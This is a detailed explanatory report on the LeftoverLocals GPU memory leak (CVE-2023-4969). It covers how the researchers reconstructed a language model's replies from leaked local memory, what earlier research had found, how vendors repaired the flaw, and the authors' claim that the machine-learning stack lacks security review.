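# Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf on LeftoverLocals and the security of the machine-learning stack

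## How LeftoverLocals leaked a language model's replies

LeftoverLocals is a security flaw in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most machine learning. On affected GPUs, one program could read data that another had left in the chip's fast memory, even when the programs belonged to different users. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2023-4969, on 16 January 2024. They demonstrated it by reconstructing a language model's replies to another user of the same machine. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) also concluded that many parts of the software and hardware behind machine learning carry unknown risks and have not been rigorously reviewed by security experts. How well one flaw supports such a broad claim depends partly on what leaked, from which chips and under what conditions.

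According to Trail of Bits' original announcement, *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen discovered the flaw while working both at the firm and as an assistant professor at UC Santa Cruz. Sorensen studies GPU concurrency (how programs behave when they run many calculations at once) and is now at Microsoft Research. Khlaaf was the engineering director of Trail of Bits' AI assurance team. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf had previously worked in formal verification and audited safety-critical software, including software for nuclear plants.

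### How a GPU shares its fast memory

A GPU is fast because it does many simple calculations at the same time. Its cores are grouped into compute units. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop card, has 84 of them, and the Qualcomm Adreno 740, a GPU for phones, has 8. All the cores can access the GPU's global memory, which is large but slow. Each compute unit also has a small, fast memory, typically 16 to 64 kilobytes (KB), that only its own cores can use. Sorensen and Khlaaf call this "local memory", following OpenCL, a programming framework that works across many makers' chips. NVIDIA calls it shared memory, and Apple calls it threadgroup memory.

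The programmer has to manage local memory, unlike an ordinary processor cache, where the hardware decides what to store. A program copies values into local memory, usually to avoid fetching them from global memory every time it needs them. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, reuses the same numbers constantly, so machine-learning code uses local memory heavily.

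Local memory holds scratch work. Sorensen (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, a conference talk on the flaw, reminded programmers that local memory need not persist and that they must save anything they want to keep to main memory. *Theodosian* (2025), a paper on speeding up computation over encrypted data, describes the same practice on NVIDIA chips. A program therefore cannot count on old values still being there when its next piece of work begins, but this does not guarantee that they are gone. LeftoverLocals is possible because they can remain.

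The programs that run on a GPU are called kernels (unrelated to operating-system kernels). Most are short and perform one basic operation, such as a single matrix multiplication. An application launches many of them in sequence, and in a simplified picture each layer of a neural network is one kernel. When two users' applications try to use the GPU at the same time, it generally runs one kernel to completion before starting the next, which may come from the other user. Sorensen and Khlaaf explain that this is because interrupting a kernel has high overhead, and kernels finish quickly enough that waiting for one causes little delay. A kernel running under this arrangement has the whole GPU to itself, including local memory.

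### The leak and the canary test

The flaw arises when the GPU switches from one user's kernel to another's. A victim's kernel copies its working values into local memory, does its calculation, writes the result to global memory and ends. On an affected GPU, the working values stay in local memory. The GPU then starts a second user's kernel and gives it the same physical memory. An attacker's kernel reads this memory before writing to it, which a normal kernel would not do, and copies whatever it finds into global memory that the attacker controls, where an ordinary program can examine it.

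GPU programming languages treat reading memory before writing to it as "undefined behaviour", meaning that their rules do not specify the result. Nothing on the affected systems prevented or logged such reads, so a victim had almost no way of noticing them. The attacker did not need administrator rights, only the ability to run GPU programs on the same machine, which ordinary applications usually have. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought that amateur programmers could at least steal the raw data. The CERT Coordination Center, which handled private reports of the flaw to vendors, described it in a public advisory as a failure of memory isolation, the guarantee that one process cannot read another's data.

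On some AMD systems, the leak occurred even though the driver cleared local memory. Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, launched a second kernel to wipe local memory after a computation. Because the GPU can switch users between any two kernels, an attacker's kernel already waiting in the queue could run between the computation and the wipe. Sorensen and Khlaaf concluded that the computation and the wipe must form one indivisible step.

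To find out which GPUs leaked, Sorensen and Khlaaf wrote two GPU programs. The "writer" repeatedly filled all of local memory with a known marker value, or canary, such as the number 123. The "listener" ran as a separate process and repeatedly copied out local memory without having written anything to it. A program on the machine's main processor then searched each copy for the canary. Since the listener had never written that number, finding it repeatedly meant that data had crossed from one process to the other. They counted a platform as vulnerable only if the listener could read the canary reliably. They observed the leak on Linux servers with several users, on Windows and Mac desktops, and between Docker containers, which are meant to keep applications on the same machine separate.

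### Which devices leaked

Sorensen and Khlaaf ran versions of this test on GPUs from seven vendors. They report testing 11 devices, but their tables list 14, eight of which leaked.

| GPU vendor | Devices in the tables | What the listener found |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (3rd generation), MacBook Air (M2) | Canary on all three |
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, Radeon RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | Canary on all three |
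| Qualcomm | Two Android phones with Snapdragon chips | Canary on both |
| Arm | Galaxy Tab A, Pixel 6, Pixel 7 | Some non-zero data, no canary |
| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 | Only zeros |
| Intel | One NUC mini-computer | Only zeros |
| Imagination | One Motorola phone | Only zeros |

The positive results are hard to explain except as leaks, but the negative ones deserve more caution. The listener did pick up something on the Arm devices, and Arm's own representatives reviewed the data and concluded that it did not come from a leak. NVIDIA confirmed that its devices were not affected, possibly because earlier researchers had already found such leaks on its GPUs. Intel did not reply, so only the test supports its negative result.

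Testing one Imagination device was not enough to rule out the leak on the company's other GPUs. The Motorola phone gave only zeros, but on 14 January 2024, two days before publication, Google told Trail of Bits that it had seen the leak on other Imagination GPUs. Imagination then added an entry for LeftoverLocals to its running list of security advisories (Imagination Technologies, 2023), covering driver releases up to and including 23.2. The leak also affected much more AMD hardware than the sample tested. *GPU Memory Leaks* (2024), AMD's bulletin on the flaw, lists entire series of Radeon cards and several of the Instinct accelerators that AMD sells for data centres.

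### From leaked numbers to readable text

A canary proves that data can cross between users, but not that the data is worth having. To show that it was, Sorensen and Khlaaf set up a victim chatting with WizardLM, a publicly available language model with 7 billion parameters. The victim ran the model on a Radeon RX 7900 XT using llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on one's own hardware. The attacker was another process on the same machine.

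The quantities follow from the design of the card. AMD's *Radeon™ RX 7900 XT*, the product's specification page, confirms the figure of 84 compute units, and each has 64 KB of local memory:

84 × 64 KB = 5,376 KB, or about 5.5 megabytes (MB) per reading

The model has about 33 layers. If the attacker takes one reading per layer, the total is

33 × 5.5 MB ≈ 181 MB

Sorensen and Khlaaf give this as the amount leaked per query, but the sum covers only one pass through the model's layers. The model makes one pass for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, so it exposes local memory repeatedly over the course of a reply.

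They estimated that about half of each reading consisted of the model's weights, the fixed numbers it acquired in training, and the other half of values the model had computed from the user's input. The weights and inputs of many layers run to hundreds of megabytes, and a single reading captured only a small part of them, so the attacker could not simply copy the whole computation and rerun it.

The attacker could also use the stolen weights to identify the model. One pass leaked about 80 MB of them, which the attacker could compare with models published on sites such as Hugging Face. Once the attacker knew which model the victim was running, they could download the full set of weights instead of stealing the rest.

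That leaves only the part of the computation that depends on the conversation, and at the last layer this part is small. The last layer multiplies a matrix by a vector:

s = W × h

Here h is a list of 4,096 numbers into which the earlier layers have condensed the conversation so far. W is the layer's table of weights, which in Sorensen's talk has 32,001 rows and 4,096 columns. The result, s, is a list of 32,001 scores, one for each token that the model could produce next. W has about 131 million entries, far too many to collect from local memory, but the attacker already has it from the public copy of the model. The vector h fits easily. As 32-bit numbers, 4,096 values take up 16 KB, a quarter of one compute unit's local memory. (Sorensen and Khlaaf give the size of this input as 4 KB, which looks like the count of values and not their size in bytes.)

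An efficient GPU routine for this multiplication keeps the whole of h in local memory because it reuses h for every row of W. An attacker who reads local memory just after the last layer has run can therefore take all of h, multiply it by the public W and obtain the token the model was about to produce. By repeating this for each token, the attacker can follow the reply more or less as the victim sees it appear. The attacker recovers only the model's replies and has to guess the user's questions from them.

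### Errors in the text and limits of the demonstration

The recovered text contained mistakes, some caused by timing. If the attacker's process got two turns on the GPU in a row, it read the same vector twice and printed a token twice. If its turn did not come directly after the last layer, it missed the token. Sometimes it read data from elsewhere in the computation instead of the last layer's input and produced junk. It could also capture a slightly damaged copy of h, which tended to produce a related word instead of the right one. In Sorensen and Khlaaf's published example, the model's reply named companies such as Google and Amazon, and the attacker's copy has "Facebook" where the model had written something else.

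Sorensen and Khlaaf described the stolen text as "more than sufficient to uncover the LLM response", and the example supports this for one reply, whose meaning is recognizable in the stolen text. But they did not publish an error rate, so readers cannot tell what proportion of tokens was wrong or whether the attack was as accurate in other conversations.

The demonstration also covered only one model on one GPU, and it used a modified version of llama.cpp. The program's original routine for multiplying a matrix by a vector stored partial sums in local memory, instead of keeping h there as described above. Sorensen and Khlaaf replaced it with their own routine, which they considered closer to good GPU practice. They wrote that a more complex method, using linear algebra, would achieve the same results without the replacement, but they did not demonstrate it.

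The canary test establishes the flaw without using a language model, so this substitution does not affect the evidence for it. However, the substitution weakens the inference that ordinary users of llama.cpp were having their chats read, or could easily have had them read, in January 2024. The unmodified program did leak data to other processes on that card. There was good reason to expect that an attacker could turn that data into text, but this had not been demonstrated.

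Sorensen and Khlaaf calculated that about 80 MB of weights would leak, and they assumed that identifying the model from them would be straightforward. That seems reasonable given how much data there is to match, but it limits the method to models whose weights the attacker can obtain. With a private model, the attacker could still capture h but would have no W to multiply it by. The attacker's program also had to be running on the same GPU while the victim was chatting, which the large cloud providers probably did not allow.

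## From one flaw to a claim about the whole stack

Sorensen and Khlaaf concluded from LeftoverLocals that many parts of "the ML development stack" "have not been rigorously reviewed by security experts". The leak came from the bottom of this stack, which is everything needed to run a model: the chip, its firmware and driver, the compiler, the mathematical libraries, the framework and the model itself.

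Sorensen and Khlaaf did not spell out how one leak shows a lack of review, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. The flaw was simple to find, since a program of fewer than ten lines could expose it and the same idea worked on GPUs from three vendors. Any thorough security review of one of these products would probably have checked for it, so either nobody had done one or the vendors had not acted on the result. A subtle flaw would have been weaker evidence, because experts can miss one even when they look hard.

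### Why GPUs had escaped scrutiny

Sorensen and Khlaaf trace the problem to the origins of GPUs in graphics, where speed was critical and the security problems that came to light generally had no serious consequences for applications. Vendors changed their designs often, which left complicated software and vague specifications. For example, they compare the documentation of instruction sets, the basic operations a chip can carry out. CPU documentation fills volumes, whereas NVIDIA "simply provides a few short tables".

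The example fits their case poorly because NVIDIA's GPU passed the leak test and AMD's failed it, even though AMD's ROCm software for GPU computing is open to inspection. A longer list of instructions would not necessarily have shown whether a chip clears its local memory. Thin documentation does not predict which chips leaked in this sample, though it does make outside review harder.

The lack of a standard check is more directly relevant. Sorensen and Khlaaf wrote that, as far as they were aware, there was no unified security specification for how GPUs must handle sensitive data, and no portable test suite (one that runs on many vendors' chips) for simple memory leaks. Sorensen was well placed to know, as an invited member since 2019 of the Khronos Group, the industry body that publishes the Vulkan and OpenCL specifications for programming GPUs.

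Users could not easily fill the gap themselves. The code that uses local memory is often deep inside linear algebra libraries, so even an application's developer may not know it is there. Few tools exist for analysing compiled GPU programs. On some newer chips, it is also unclear whether the system uses local memory for its own purposes. Sorensen and Khlaaf cite Apple's dynamic caching, which has no clear specification on this point.

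Programmers expect better of CPUs, where the operating system zeroes a page of memory before giving it to another process. In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) had explained part of the difference a decade earlier. Once a program sends data to an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA's driver, rather than the operating system, controls who can read it. They wrote that operating systems' isolation mechanisms usually undergo thorough review, while GPU drivers do not. They also complained that GPU makers' documentation was generic and incomplete, and that drivers put performance ahead of isolation.

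### Earlier reports of the same kind of leak

Much of the diagnosis was therefore ten years old, and so was the experiment, which is a problem for the claim that experts had not reviewed the technology. Di Pietro and colleagues ran two processes on each of two NVIDIA cards, a Tesla C2050 for high-performance computing and a GeForce GT 640 for consumers. The first process repeatedly filled shared memory, NVIDIA's name for local memory, with a known sequence of numbers. The second read that memory without having written to it and recovered every number in the original order. The canary test for LeftoverLocals is essentially the same. The leak lasted only while the first process was running, because NVIDIA's software cleared shared memory before that process exited.

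Di Pietro and colleagues also found leaks through global memory and through registers, the small stores that hold the values a core is working on. They used the global-memory leak to attack a published GPU program for AES encryption. The attack recovered the plaintext or part of the key in about 30% of attempts on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla. However, the attacker had to know part of the key already to recognize it in memory.

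Two papers in 2014 found the problem in other settings. In *Stealing Webpages Rendered on Your Browser by Exploiting GPU Vulnerabilities*, Lee, Kim and colleagues reported that neither NVIDIA's nor AMD's GPUs cleared newly allocated memory. They could infer which pages a user had visited from the images that the Chromium and Firefox browsers left behind, with an accuracy of up to 95.4%. *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, by Maurice, Neumann and colleagues, showed in the laboratory that one virtual machine, the kind of software-defined computer that cloud providers rent out, could read what an earlier one had left in the global memory of the same NVIDIA GPU. The memory was cleared only in some configurations with error correction switched on, which the researchers concluded was a side effect rather than a security measure.

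Sorensen and Khlaaf cite all three papers but say the earlier work on local memory covered only NVIDIA and did not discuss uses such as machine learning. That describes the leak papers fairly, but the threat to neural networks was not new either. UC Riverside (2018) reported that researchers had worked out the structure of a victim's network, such as the number of neurons in a layer, from a GPU's performance counters, which record activity on the chip. The researchers shared a draft with the security teams at AMD and Intel.

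LeftoverLocals is thus a less original discovery than the attention to it might suggest, but the earlier papers make the charge against the vendors more serious. Engineers at AMD, Apple or Qualcomm could have repeated the 2013 experiment on their own chips. AMD had the clearest warning, because Lee and colleagues had found uncleared memory on its GPUs. Di Pietro and colleagues had also tested a remedy, clearing shared memory at the end of a kernel, which added an average of 1.66 milliseconds on the GeForce and 0.27 on the Tesla. They thought this delay too small to notice, though it could add up in an application that launches thousands of short kernels.

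Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that the published research is part of the reason NVIDIA's newer GPU did not leak. If so, outside scrutiny worked where researchers applied it, and the phrase "not rigorously reviewed" needs a narrow reading. Experts had examined GPUs, but they were mostly academics working from outside on one company's chips, and nobody had checked systematically across vendors. More recently, Saileshwar, one of the researchers behind a different attack on NVIDIA GPUs, gave a similar assessment in the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, saying that work on GPU security was "just beginning".

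### The rule that Vulkan already contained

The complaint about vague specifications is also in some tension with a passage that Sorensen and Khlaaf quote from the specification of Vulkan, an interface for programming GPUs from many vendors. An operating system makes certain guarantees about whether one process can see another's memory. The passage forbids a Vulkan implementation (in practice, largely the vendor's driver) from breaking those guarantees "for any memory allocation". Sorensen and Khlaaf call this a reasonable definition of security and say that several platforms clearly violate it.

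If they are right, these vendors broke an existing rule, and a better specification might not have helped. Khronos provides conformance tests, which check whether a product behaves as its specification requires, but Sorensen and Khlaaf knew of no portable test that would catch a simple leak, so a vendor could break the rule without finding out. The failure would then be in checking rules rather than writing them, which hardly weakens a claim about missing review.

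The Vulkan rule also covers only part of the problem. Sorensen and Khlaaf tested the AMD and Qualcomm devices through Vulkan, but all three Apple devices through Metal, Apple's own interface. Vulkan's specification does not govern Metal, so the rule applies to five of the eight devices that leaked. The quoted passage also does not mention local memory. A driver developer could have taken "memory allocation" to mean the buffers that an application explicitly requests, not the scratch space that a kernel receives when it starts. Sorensen and Khlaaf's broader reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but naming local memory in the specification would have removed the ambiguity.

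### Who could share a GPU with a victim

The leak's practical importance depends on whether an attacker could share the victim's GPU. Sorensen and Khlaaf conceded that large cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft were unlikely to let customers share one. Providers that do divide a GPU may use technology from NVIDIA or AMD that physically partitions the chip, so that customers do not share local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf accepted that many cloud systems might not be vulnerable, but said they could not be sure because outsiders can see so little of how these systems work.

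This reply is weak on its own, since ignorance about a system is not evidence of a flaw in it. But Maurice and colleagues had met the same obstacle when they tested Amazon's cloud. They could not confirm any leak from one customer's machine to another's, but this proved little because they could not guarantee that a second rented machine would use the same GPU as the first. Amazon's security team told them that it was already addressing such concerns before it gave a machine to a new customer. Without details of how Amazon cleared the memory, they could not verify that it did so correctly.

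The leak posed a clearer risk on machines that several people use directly, such as the Linux servers where Sorensen and Khlaaf observed it. It added less risk on a personal computer, where a malicious program running under the owner's account can often read the owner's files anyway.

Phones keep apps apart more strictly. Sorensen and Khlaaf could run GPU programs from two apps at once only in very specific circumstances, and a listening app could not work in the background while the victim's app was in the foreground. But they observed the leak when the two apps ran side by side, and when the attacker's app moved to the foreground soon after the victim's. As with clouds, they found no clear documentation of the restrictions, so they would not say definitively whether phones were vulnerable.

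Browsers appeared to be safe from this leak. WebGL, the older web graphics interface, does not give a page the low-level access that the attack needs. The newer WebGPU lets a page use local memory, but it sets the memory to zero first and checks that the page's code stays within its own area. Sorensen and Khlaaf wrote a listener for WebGPU and saw only zeros, even on devices that leaked through other interfaces. They noted that the checks slow programs down and that a bug in a GPU compiler might bypass them.

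The contrast between WebGPU and the drivers beneath it helps Sorensen and Khlaaf's argument. Browsers run code from untrusted websites, so WebGPU's designers protected local memory, while the vendors' own software on the same devices did not. However, clearing memory does not stop every attack from a web page. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Shows Risks of Browsers Giving Websites Access to GPU* describes how researchers in Austria and France used WebGPU to attack AMD and NVIDIA cards through a cache side channel, which reveals what other programs are doing by their effect on a shared cache.

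Limited exposure may explain why vendors had not paid for a review of GPUs, but it does not show that experts had reviewed them. A company that expects one user per GPU has little reason to test the isolation between users. Sorensen and Khlaaf answer that this expectation is becoming outdated. A growing number of cloud providers rent out GPUs under varying policies, and ordinary apps can now run GPU programs without special permission.

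### Open models on closed hardware

Sorensen and Khlaaf argue that an open model still runs on closed hardware and drivers, so inspecting the model cannot reveal a leak in either. They were responding to people who consider open models safer because anyone can inspect them, and they cite an article in *Nature* which, by their account, claimed that only open-source generative models could "safely" revolutionize health care. Open models were also easier targets, since their weights are public. Hugging Face was already working with AMD, and Meta with Qualcomm, to pair such models with affected chips.

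The reply is correct about the limits of openness, but a closed model on the same GPU would leak its working values too. It isn't quite right to blame closed software either, because the Mesa drivers, which leaked on AMD cards, are open source. Maurice and colleagues also found that data leaked under Nouveau, an open-source driver for NVIDIA cards, just as it did under NVIDIA's own driver. Publishing code allows anyone to review it but doesn't ensure that someone will.

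Sorensen and Khlaaf also write that open models had "yet to be" rigorously audited. LeftoverLocals cannot support that claim, because the data leaked from a layer below both the model and llama.cpp, the program that ran it. For evidence about the upper layers, they cite an earlier Trail of Bits audit of YOLOv7, a vision model, in a footnote.

### What the YOLOv7 audit found

YOLOv7 detects objects in images and video in real time. Researchers at Academia Sinica in Taiwan developed it, and other programmers had made more than 3,000 copies of its code to build on. Khlaaf wrote the full audit report, *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (2023), with Crighton, Ghosh and six others. It describes four engineer-weeks of work in two stages. Two consultants first drew up a threat model, an account of what needs protecting, from whom, and how it could be attacked. They identified twelve scenarios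 in which an attacker might compromise the training data, the host computer or YOLOv7 itself. Two other consultants then reviewed the most critical code by hand and with automated tools.

They found 12 issues and rated five of them high severity. Trail of Bits' public summary, *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023), reports 11 vulnerabilities at the start but 12 security issues further down. The twelfth may be the code's lack of tests, which is a weakness in development and not itself a vulnerability.

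Five of the issues could each have let an attacker run code on a victim's computer. YOLOv7 reads a model's design from a configuration file, and it passed the contents to a Python function that executes whatever text it receives. People often download these files from other websites, so an attacker could take over a machine by tampering with one. Model files carried a similar risk because YOLOv7 stores them in pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it.

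Another finding, more specific to machine learning, concerned tracing, a PyTorch feature that YOLOv7 uses to prepare a model for deployment. Tracing runs the model on a sample input and records the operations, so it can miss behaviour that occurs only with other kinds of input. The reviewers produced an input on which the original and the traced model gave different outputs. An attacker could therefore publish a model that passed inspection and misbehaved only after tracing.

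Crighton and colleagues concluded that YOLOv7 was unsuitable for security-critical uses such as autonomous vehicles. Trail of Bits tried several times to reach the maintainers, got no reply, and published in November 2023 with the problems unfixed.

The audit supports the claim about missing review, much as the GPU leak does. Executing text from an outside file is a well-known mistake, and a short review found it in popular code. But Trail of Bits stressed that YOLOv7 was an academic prototype, never intended for production, and flaws in such a project are weak evidence about professionally maintained software. The problem with pickle generalizes best, because the format is common throughout machine learning. Trail of Bits sells security reviews, so it benefits commercially if people believe more software needs them, but others can check its findings in the published code.

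Two months before LeftoverLocals became public, the firm's summary of the audit had already stated that "few" of the open-source projects behind many machine-learning systems had "been rigorously reviewed". Sorensen and Khlaaf extended their firm's judgement about software to hardware. Their evidence is good for GPUs, limited to one example for the code around a model, and weakest for the layers in between. Crighton and colleagues treated third-party dependencies, which include PyTorch, as out of scope, and Sorensen and Khlaaf used a mathematical library in their demonstration without auditing it.

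## What the authors asked for and what was done

Sorensen and Khlaaf ended their disclosure by asking GPU vendors, researchers and developers for three things. The first was a detailed threat model that considers the types of data GPUs process and how an attacker could compromise them. The second was a study of the whole execution stack, from application to chip, to work out where GPU security properties belong and which layer should enforce them. The third was "significant testing and auditing". They added that the many new AI chips then in development would also need rigorous security analysis.

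A threat model for local memory would have listed the data that passes through it and considered whose program runs next on the same chip. That analysis would probably have exposed LeftoverLocals without any testing. It was also unclear who was responsible for preventing the leak. It occurred on a Windows machine with an AMD card, among other systems, but Microsoft told the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) that the behaviour was "by design" and closed the case. Its short statement does not explain why, though Microsoft may have considered clearing the memory to be the driver's job. CERT/CC expected a solution to require cooperation among hardware makers, software suppliers, programmers, system integrators and standards bodies. In slides for a talk later in 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf still listed "Where do we specify/test this?" as a task.

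Sorensen and Khlaaf named no organization, deadline or measure of success in their requests, so it is hard to tell when anyone has met them. The repairs to the flaw itself are easier to track.

### Four months of private warning

Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. Three days later CERT/CC began contacting vendors, with 11 December as the preliminary date for publication. AMD and Qualcomm acknowledged the report within the week. In November Trail of Bits postponed publication to 16 January 2024 because vendors had asked for more time. By Trail of Bits' count, the vendors had 125 days, compared with the usual 90.

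| Company | Repairs by 16 January 2024 | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Imagination | Fixed driver kit, available to customers since December 2023 | Device makers still had to pass it on |
| Qualcomm | Firmware patch for some devices | Other devices possibly still leaking |
| Apple | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips; an older iPad apparently patched | MacBook Air (M2) still leaking |
| Google | ChromeOS releases with mitigations for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs | No help to users of other systems |
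| AMD | None of its own; still investigating | Devices still leaking |

Imagination was the quickest, although the one Imagination phone in Trail of Bits' sample had not leaked data. Neither Imagination nor Qualcomm could complete the repair alone. Qualcomm advised people to install updates "as they become available from their device makers", which could be long after the chip company had finished its work.

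Apple was the hardest to reach. CERT/CC tried several times, and Sorensen and Khlaaf report that Apple replied only three days before publication. They had retested some devices on 10 January and found that the third-generation iPad Air no longer appeared to leak, while the M2 MacBook Air still did. Apple confirmed that its newest chips had fixes but did not tell them which patches it had sent to older devices. The iPad's A12 chip is older than the M2. Apple must have fixed it through software, so a leaking chip did not always need replacing. It is unclear whether the same method would have worked on the M2.

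Companies other than the chip's maker can also release mitigations. Google planned to do so for AMD GPUs in ChromeOS on the day of disclosure, when AMD had none to offer. Trail of Bits does not describe how Google's mitigations worked or how completely they closed the leak.

### What a correct repair has to do

On a GPU that runs one kernel at a time, a safe handover from one user to another has three steps:

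1. The victim's kernel finishes its calculation and saves the result to global memory.
2. The system overwrites the local memory that the kernel used, for example with zeros.
3. The GPU starts a kernel belonging to someone else.

Sorensen and Khlaaf require that nothing come between the first two steps, which Mesa's separate wipe kernel could not guarantee. One way to meet this requirement is to put the wipe at the end of the victim's own kernel. GPUs generally switch users only between kernels, so an attacker's code cannot run before the wipe finishes. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggested this as a stopgap for people whose vendor had no patch, but doubted that many could use it.

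To wipe local memory, the developer would have to change every kernel that uses it, including kernels in libraries that somebody else wrote and optimized. The compiler may then delete the wipe, because compilers remove work that appears unnecessary, such as writing zeros that the program never reads. The developer can mark the memory as "volatile" to prevent this, but would find it hard to confirm that the finished program still contains the wipe. The wipe also takes time and protects only that developer's kernels, and people using the application have no easy way of knowing whether the developer added it.

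Sorensen and Khlaaf thought a compiler might be able to add the wipe automatically. They also mentioned the blunt alternative of not sharing GPUs at all. They preferred to fix the problem at a lower level, such as the driver. That seems right, because a driver can cover every application on a machine and its maker knows how the chip schedules tasks.

### AMD's isolation mode

AMD eventually took the lower-level route. In its bulletin on the flaw, AMD describes a new operating mode that prevents processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. The mode is off unless an administrator turns it on.

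Leftover data can't be cleared safely while two users' programs overlap on the chip, because there is no moment when one has finished and the other has yet to start. Making the programs take turns instead of running in parallel creates that moment. AMD expects most of the slowdown to come from this change, depending on how many processes would otherwise have run together, and a smaller part to come from the clearing itself. It gives no figures for either.

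Linux has what appears to be the same mode, and its design is public. *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how the driver serializes access to the GPU's graphics engine, for both graphics and computing, and runs a "cleaner shader" (a GPU program) between processes. The shader clears the general-purpose registers and the Local Data Store, AMD's name for local memory. AMD's bulletin mentions only registers, but the Linux documentation makes clear that the mode also covers the memory in which Sorensen and Khlaaf found the leak.

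The cleaner shader is a separate program, as Mesa's wipe was, but the GPU's firmware controls when it runs. According to Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver*, the firmware of the command processor, which hands out work to the rest of the chip, runs the cleaner between processes. An AMD engineer quoted in a separate Phoronix article explained that it runs automatically at the end of each workload "before the next workload starts". An attacker's job should therefore be unable to run before the cleaner does. In principle this meets Sorensen and Khlaaf's condition, and running their canary test with the mode on and off would check it directly.

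Administrators can apply the mode to a whole GPU or, on chips that support it, to individual partitions. They can also leave it off and run the cleaner by hand. The documentation suggests this for a computer with one user at a time, where the login software could run the cleaner whenever somebody logs out. That would protect the person who has just logged out, but it would not protect two people using the machine at once from each other.

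AMD has been inconsistent about how the fix affects performance. Its engineers wrote in the Linux patches that the cleaner shader "helps improve GPU performance and resource utilization", but in its bulletin AMD warns administrators to expect a slowdown. The bulletin's account is more plausible, since clearing memory and making programs wait both take time.

In 2025 the engineers also let administrators keep processes apart while switching the cleaner shader off, a change that Deucher (2025), in *[PATCH] drm/amdgpu*, approved subject to a correction to the documentation. With that combination, programs would take turns on a GPU that is not cleaned in between, which is the situation in which LeftoverLocals arose. The option may have good uses, but a machine with "isolation" turned on is not necessarily protected from this leak.

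### How long AMD's repairs took

AMD missed several of its own targets. According to Sorensen and Khlaaf's slides, it aimed for a patch by the end of April 2024, but it began rolling out fixes in May. That month, Keshri (2023) noted in *CVE-2023-4969 hw*, Red Hat's bug tracker entry for the flaw, that AMD now aimed to release a host driver in July. In November, AMD changed the version number of a planned driver from 24 to 25, which suggests that the release had been delayed until the following year.

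AMD fixed its most expensive products first. In May 2024 it had a fix ready for virtual machines sharing the Instinct MI300X, a data-centre accelerator. The Linux patches also began with Instinct chips. This order was sensible if the main danger was on machines with several users. Owners of ordinary graphics cards waited much longer. The series that includes the Radeon RX 7900 XT, on which Sorensen and Khlaaf had reconstructed a chat, got its Windows fix on 5 June 2025, almost 17 months after publication.

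AMD last revised its LeftoverLocals bulletin on 18 July 2025. At that point it still had no Windows fix for the older RX 5000, RX 6000 and Vega series and was targeting October 2025. In May 2026, the bulletin still listed the October releases as planned.

AMD's bulletin was out of date by then and did not show that some of the missing drivers had been released. Dell's advisory *DSA-2024-051*, first published in August 2025, lists a fixed driver dated 15 December 2025 for desktop cards in the RX 5000, 6000 and 7000 series. Dell released fixes for many of its office computers in February 2026 and for several laptops in April, more than two years after the disclosure.

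Installing one of these drivers is not enough if the mode is still off by default, as AMD described it. The owner also has to find the setting, turn it on and accept the slowdown. Leaving the mode off by default is defensible for a home computer, where the leak adds little risk. It is harder to defend for a shared server, whose users may assume that the system keeps their data separate and cannot change the setting themselves. AMD has an incentive to leave the mode off, since customers compare graphics cards by speed. The default reflects the same preference for performance over isolation that Di Pietro and colleagues criticized in 2013.

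The work had some value beyond this flaw. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, a bulletin on a later leak, lists largely the same fixes as those for LeftoverLocals, so one mechanism seems to work for both.

### Khronos and the missing rule

Trail of Bits brought Khronos into the disclosure in September 2023, and Khronos put the Trail of Bits researchers in touch with several affected vendors. Khronos's president, Neil Trevett, welcomed the work in a statement issued before publication and wrote that Khronos was "diligently exploring additional actions" on specifications, conformance testing and cooperation with vendors.

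Since then, Khronos does not appear to have announced a new rule on leftover local memory or a conformance test for the leak, though it may have made a smaller change without publicity. The closest later addition to Vulkan is *VK_EXT_zero_initialize_device_memory*, an optional extension from April 2025 that lets an application request that newly allocated memory be zeroed. Its designers wanted to avoid wasted work and make programs behave the same way on different systems. They note that Vulkan does not guarantee by default that such memory is cleared, and that operating systems differ widely in how they handle it.

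The extension would not have stopped LeftoverLocals, because it applies to memory that an application explicitly allocates, not to the local memory inside a compute unit. It also relies on the program receiving the memory to request that it be cleared, which an attacker would not do.

Vulkan has had a similar option for local memory since 2020, three years before Sorensen found the leak. Khronos explained at the time that programs running untrusted content, such as web browsers, commonly set memory to zero to defeat "memory-scraping attacks". The option suits browsers because a browser prepares every web page's GPU code and can have the memory cleared each time. No program does this for ordinary applications, so their protection was left to the driver. The contributors to the 2020 extension included engineers from Google, NVIDIA and Intel, so people who helped write the specification already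 understood the danger.

The public vulnerability record adds some confusion about what Khronos had to fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), the entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists particular versions of OpenCL and Vulkan as vulnerable products. Both are specifications, so updating them would not clear any memory.

### MC Mutants and how to test a rule

Sorensen's research group had already shown how testing can support a GPU specification, though for a different kind of rule. In *MC Mutants*, Levine, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested memory consistency, the rules for what a program may read when its threads (parallel strands of work) share memory.

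Suppose a memory location holds 0. One thread changes it to 1 while another reads it twice. The second thread may see 0 and then 1, but it must never see 1 and then 0, because neither thread changes the value back. To test a GPU, researchers run this small program many times and look for the forbidden result. But a faulty GPU may produce it extremely rarely, so a million clean runs could mean either that the GPU is correct or that the test never created the conditions that trigger the fault.

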